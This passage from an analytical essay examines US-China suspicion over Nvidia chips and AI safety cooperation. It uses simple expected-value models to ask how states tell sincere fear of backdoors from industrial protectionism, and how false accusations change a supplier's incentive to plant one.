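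Nvidia could not disprove the allegation, and the Chinese market for its chips shrank. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, although the US government still allowed it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

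That last step should not be credited to the backdoor allegation, because by then Nvidia was under suspicion in Washington as a target of Chinese intelligence. Little more than a year had passed since Beijing began to suspect the company of being a tool of American intelligence. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had resigned that month during a board investigation. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports claims that he had been romantically involved with a woman recruited by China's Ministry of State Security. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there. According to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026), the American argument was now about whether Washington was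 doing enough to keep the chips out of Chinese hands.

### Safety talks as a means of containment

China has expressed a different worry about cooperation on AI safety. Before the two governments resumed their talks in September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) connects this warning with remarks in July by Xi Jinping, who said that AI must always stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

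Yuyuan Tantian was warning about testing standards that hold a country back, not about backdoors. A standard can do this while working exactly as written, for instance by requiring months of tests that only the leading country's laboratories can complete quickly. Engineers could search the test software and find nothing, because the harm would lie in the openly stated rules. Remedies for backdoors, such as publishing the source code and having others rebuild the software independently, would therefore not reassure a recipient. The recipient would want to help write the standard, or to see the supplier's own companies bound by it.

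The worry does not seem to come from indifference to safety. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. She thinks trust is unrealistic and recommends that each side learn enough about the other's fears and actions to stop assuming the worst. That would help the recipient somewhat, because a government that knows why its rival wants safer AI can make a better guess at v and C, even if it can't check the tool.

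### Sincere suspicion and industrial policy

A government may also talk about backdoors because it wants its own companies to win the business. If refusing the foreign product gains it D, in orders and experience for domestic makers, it should accept only if q < (S − D)/(S + L). With S = 1, L = 50 and D = 0.9, the threshold is 0.2%. If D is larger than S, the government will refuse even if it knows that the product is clean, and any security complaint is a pretext. If D is smaller than S, the government can refuse out of a real suspicion that would not have been decisive by itself. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell industrial policy from sincere fear, and officials may not separate the two in their own minds.

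A suspicious state's own use of a product is evidence of how much it fears that product. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) reports that procurement records revealed in November 2026 that a Chinese university with close ties to military research had acquired Nvidia's H200 chips despite American restrictions. That fits poorly with a deep fear of American chips. But a state's researchers may want fast computers even while its regulators worry about sabotage. The university may also have kept its machines disconnected from outside networks so that a remote signal could not reach them.

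A more telling sign is what would satisfy the recipient. A sincere recipient should be able to name a test, document or design change that would settle the matter, or at least make the product usable for less sensitive work. It should also be equally strict with other foreign suppliers that have a similar motive and opportunity, and less strict with those that don't. A government that wants to protect its own industry will object to all foreign suppliers, however friendly, and will find a new complaint when the old one is answered.

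A good remedy for suspicion is to offer the design so that the recipient can build the tool itself. The offer is a poor test of whether the suspicion is sincere, though, because a recipient that distrusts foreign devices and one that wants the work for its own factories would both accept. Only a recipient that did not want the cooperation at all would still refuse. The supplier of a safety tool hardly needs to tell the first two apart, since it wants the rival's weapons to be safe and isn't trying to sell anything.

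American officials face the same accusation. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) argued that Washington had wanted tighter chip controls long before Huang resigned and was using the scandal as a pretext. Global Times is a state newspaper and not a neutral source, but the controls did come first. Both governments have some real grounds for fear and some commercial interest in exaggerating them, though each can recognize that interest more easily in the other than in itself.

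False accusations give suppliers less reason to be honest. Suppose a supplier that hides a backdoor has a 10% chance each year of being publicly accused, and an accusation means a loss of 20. If honest suppliers were never accused, the backdoor would add 2 a year in expected losses, and an agency that valued the intelligence at 1 a year would leave it out. But if an honest supplier has a 6% chance of the same accusation, and outsiders can't tell which charges are true, the backdoor adds only four percentage points of risk. The expected extra loss falls to 0.8 a year, which is less than the intelligence is worth, so the agency would include the backdoor. A recipient that relies on fear of discovery therefore has a selfish reason to accuse suppliers only when it has evidence, and to clear them publicly when an inspection finds nothing.
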